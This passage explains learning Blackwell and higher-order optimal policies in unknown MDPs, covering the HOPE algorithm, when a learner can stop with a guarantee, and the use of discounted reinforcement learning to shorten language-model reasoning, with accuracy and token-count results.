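Their learner acts in an unknown communicating MDP, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. After each step it recommends a policy. For every order $n$, they constructed an algorithm whose probability of recommending a policy that is not $n$-discount optimal goes to 0, whatever the MDP. Another version does the same for Blackwell optimality. The algorithm, HOPE, picks actions uniformly at random and runs policy iteration on the estimated model. At step $t$, it keeps every action that is within $t^{-1/4}$ of the best at each order, then compares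 the remaining actions at the next order.

The estimation errors shrink roughly like $t^{-1/2}$, faster than the tolerance, so true ties still count as ties in the long run. The tolerance also eventually falls below every real difference. In the two-state example, suppose the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 steps, the learner has tried each action about 2,500 times, and the estimated difference between the rewards for staying is typically off by about 0.03. This error is well within the tolerance of 0.1, so HOPE treats the two rewards as equal and recommends settling in state 1 because of its higher bias.

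If the true reward for staying in state 2 were 2.05, this recommendation would be wrong. HOPE would correct it only when the tolerance fell below 0.05, after about 160,000 steps.

Higher orders may need far more data. The proof bounds the error in each coefficient by a multiple of the error in the model, and this multiple grows exponentially with the order. With two states and a policy that takes ten steps on average to reach its recurrent states, each further order multiplies the bound by 1,920.

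### When a learner can stop

HOPE's recommendations become reliable, but the algorithm does not indicate when. Consider a learner that chooses when to stop and whose final recommendation must be wrong with probability at most δ in every communicating MDP. Boone and Tuynman proved that such a learner can be certain to stop eventually in a given MDP, for every δ, only if that MDP has a unique Bellman optimal policy. If it does, HOPE with a suitable stopping rule meets both requirements. The condition is the same whether the goal is the highest gain, the highest bias or Blackwell optimality.

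Although only one policy is bias optimal in the two-state example, the policy that settles in state 1 and the one that settles in state 2 both satisfy the first two optimality equations. Both are therefore Bellman optimal, so no learner with the guarantee is certain to stop.

The proof that uniqueness is necessary changes the model slightly to favour any chosen Bellman optimal policy π:

1. Lower the reward of every action that π does not take by a tiny amount. This makes π the only Bellman optimal policy.
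2. Give every action a tiny probability of sending the process to a random state, and adjust the rewards so that the bias of π stays the same. Every state is now recurrent, so any departure from π recurs at a positive rate and lowers the gain.

In the new model, π is the only policy with the highest gain, so it is the only optimal policy at every order. The construction requires π to have a single recurrent class, but an MDP with several Bellman optimal policies always has several such policies. Two of them give two models that are arbitrarily close to the original and have no optimal policy in common. A learner that stops in the original model does so after a finite history, which is almost as likely in either new model, so its recommendation would be wrong in at least one of them.

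If the Bellman optimal policy is unique, every other action has a strictly negative advantage, and small enough errors cannot reverse the sign. Boone and Tuynman calculate a distance within which every model has the same unique Bellman optimal policy. The learner stops when its margin of error is below that distance for the estimated model. This rule is easy to compute but very conservative. If staying in state 2 gave a reward of 1.9, with all rewards then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rule would take tens of millions of steps for δ = 0.05. With a difference of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take about a hundred times as many. How many steps are necessary is an open question.

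Boone and Gaujal (2023) had earlier studied deterministic transitions in *Identification of Blackwell Optimal Policies for Deterministic MDPs*, where they let the learner try any action in any state at will. They found that a learner can reliably identify Blackwell optimal policies only if a single cycle has the highest average reward and the bias-optimal policy is unique. They also showed that both conditions hold with probability 1 when a deterministic model's mean rewards are drawn at random.

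Exact ties are thus mathematically exceptional, but people who design models routinely create them with symmetric layouts, equal costs and many rewards of 0. In the borrowing example, the learner would have to establish that the loan carries exactly zero interest, which no amount of data can show. A learner who knows in advance that the interest is zero can avoid the problem, since the theorem assumes that every nearby model is possible.

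When the Bellman optimal policy is unique, it is also the only bias-optimal and the only Blackwell optimal policy. The higher orders of optimality therefore matter only in models where a learner can never confirm that its answer is correct. HOPE learns the criteria beyond Bellman optimality in the limit, so the slides' conclusion that they "cannot be learned" is too strong.

Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for nearly optimal policies instead. It is not clear what that would mean for Blackwell optimality. Boone and Gaujal point out that the criterion is a hierarchy, so it has no concept of a nearly optimal policy.

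### Discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning

One recent use of Blackwell optimality concerns language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Long reasoning is slow and expensive. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step in an MDP with a maximum length. A correct final answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Without discounting, the expected reward is simply the model's accuracy $p$. With discounting, it is

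$$p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big] + \text{an error of order } (1-\gamma)^2,$$

where $L$ is the average length of the successful attempts.

Every policy here has gain 0, its bias is its accuracy, and length enters at order 1. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful attempts. Grand-Clément and Petrik's Blackwell threshold exists for any finite set of policies. At discount factors below it, a less accurate policy can be optimal. For example, a policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time in 400 tokens beats one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in 200 tokens only if γ is above about 0.9997.

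Ayoub and colleagues searched for the lowest γ that preserved the training accuracy of the undiscounted version, rather than calculating the threshold for their models. They counted only reasoning tokens when discounting the reward for a correct answer. Discounting over the whole response lowered scores on the school mathematics test GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized rapid changes in the policy, since a model can otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

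These are some of the results:

| Test | Model | Accuracy without and with discounting (%) | Average tokens without and with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06, 91.07 | 218, 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87, 81.07 | 125, 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80, 64.55 | 491, 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48, 24.75 | 328, 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.00, 61.00 | 1,134, 716 |
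| OLYMPIAD | Phi-4 | 36.91, 35.67 | 1,060, 708 |
| OLYMPIAD | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.13, 34.76 | 798, 684 |

On GSM8K and MATH, responses became 13 to 22 per cent shorter and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lowering γ further kept shortening responses but eventually reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts.

The theory explains the savings only in part. Under Blackwell optimality, any gain in accuracy outweighs any saving in length, so a policy that is right 0.01 per cent more often is better even if its reasoning is ten times as long. Trained models are unlikely to tie exactly on accuracy, so discounting with γ above the threshold would select the most accurate policy, whatever its length. The search for the lowest harmless γ probably ends below the threshold, where discounting gives up differences in accuracy too small to measure in return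 for shorter reasoning. The resulting policy is not Blackwell optimal, though the trade is a good one for most users.

The theory also does not predict that discounting will raise accuracy, because an optimal undiscounted policy already has the highest accuracy possible. Yet discounting raised Phi-4's accuracy on AMC 2023 by ten points. The undiscounted training may not have reached the optimum, and the test is small enough that chance could have contributed.

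The theorem also covers different policies from those that training searches. Ayoub and colleagues bound the threshold for the policies they deploy, which always pick the most probable token and are finite in number. Training adjusts continuous parameters, so it searches an infinite set of randomized policies, and an infinite set may have no Blackwell threshold. Also, making the best randomized policy always pick its most probable token need not produce the best deterministic policy.
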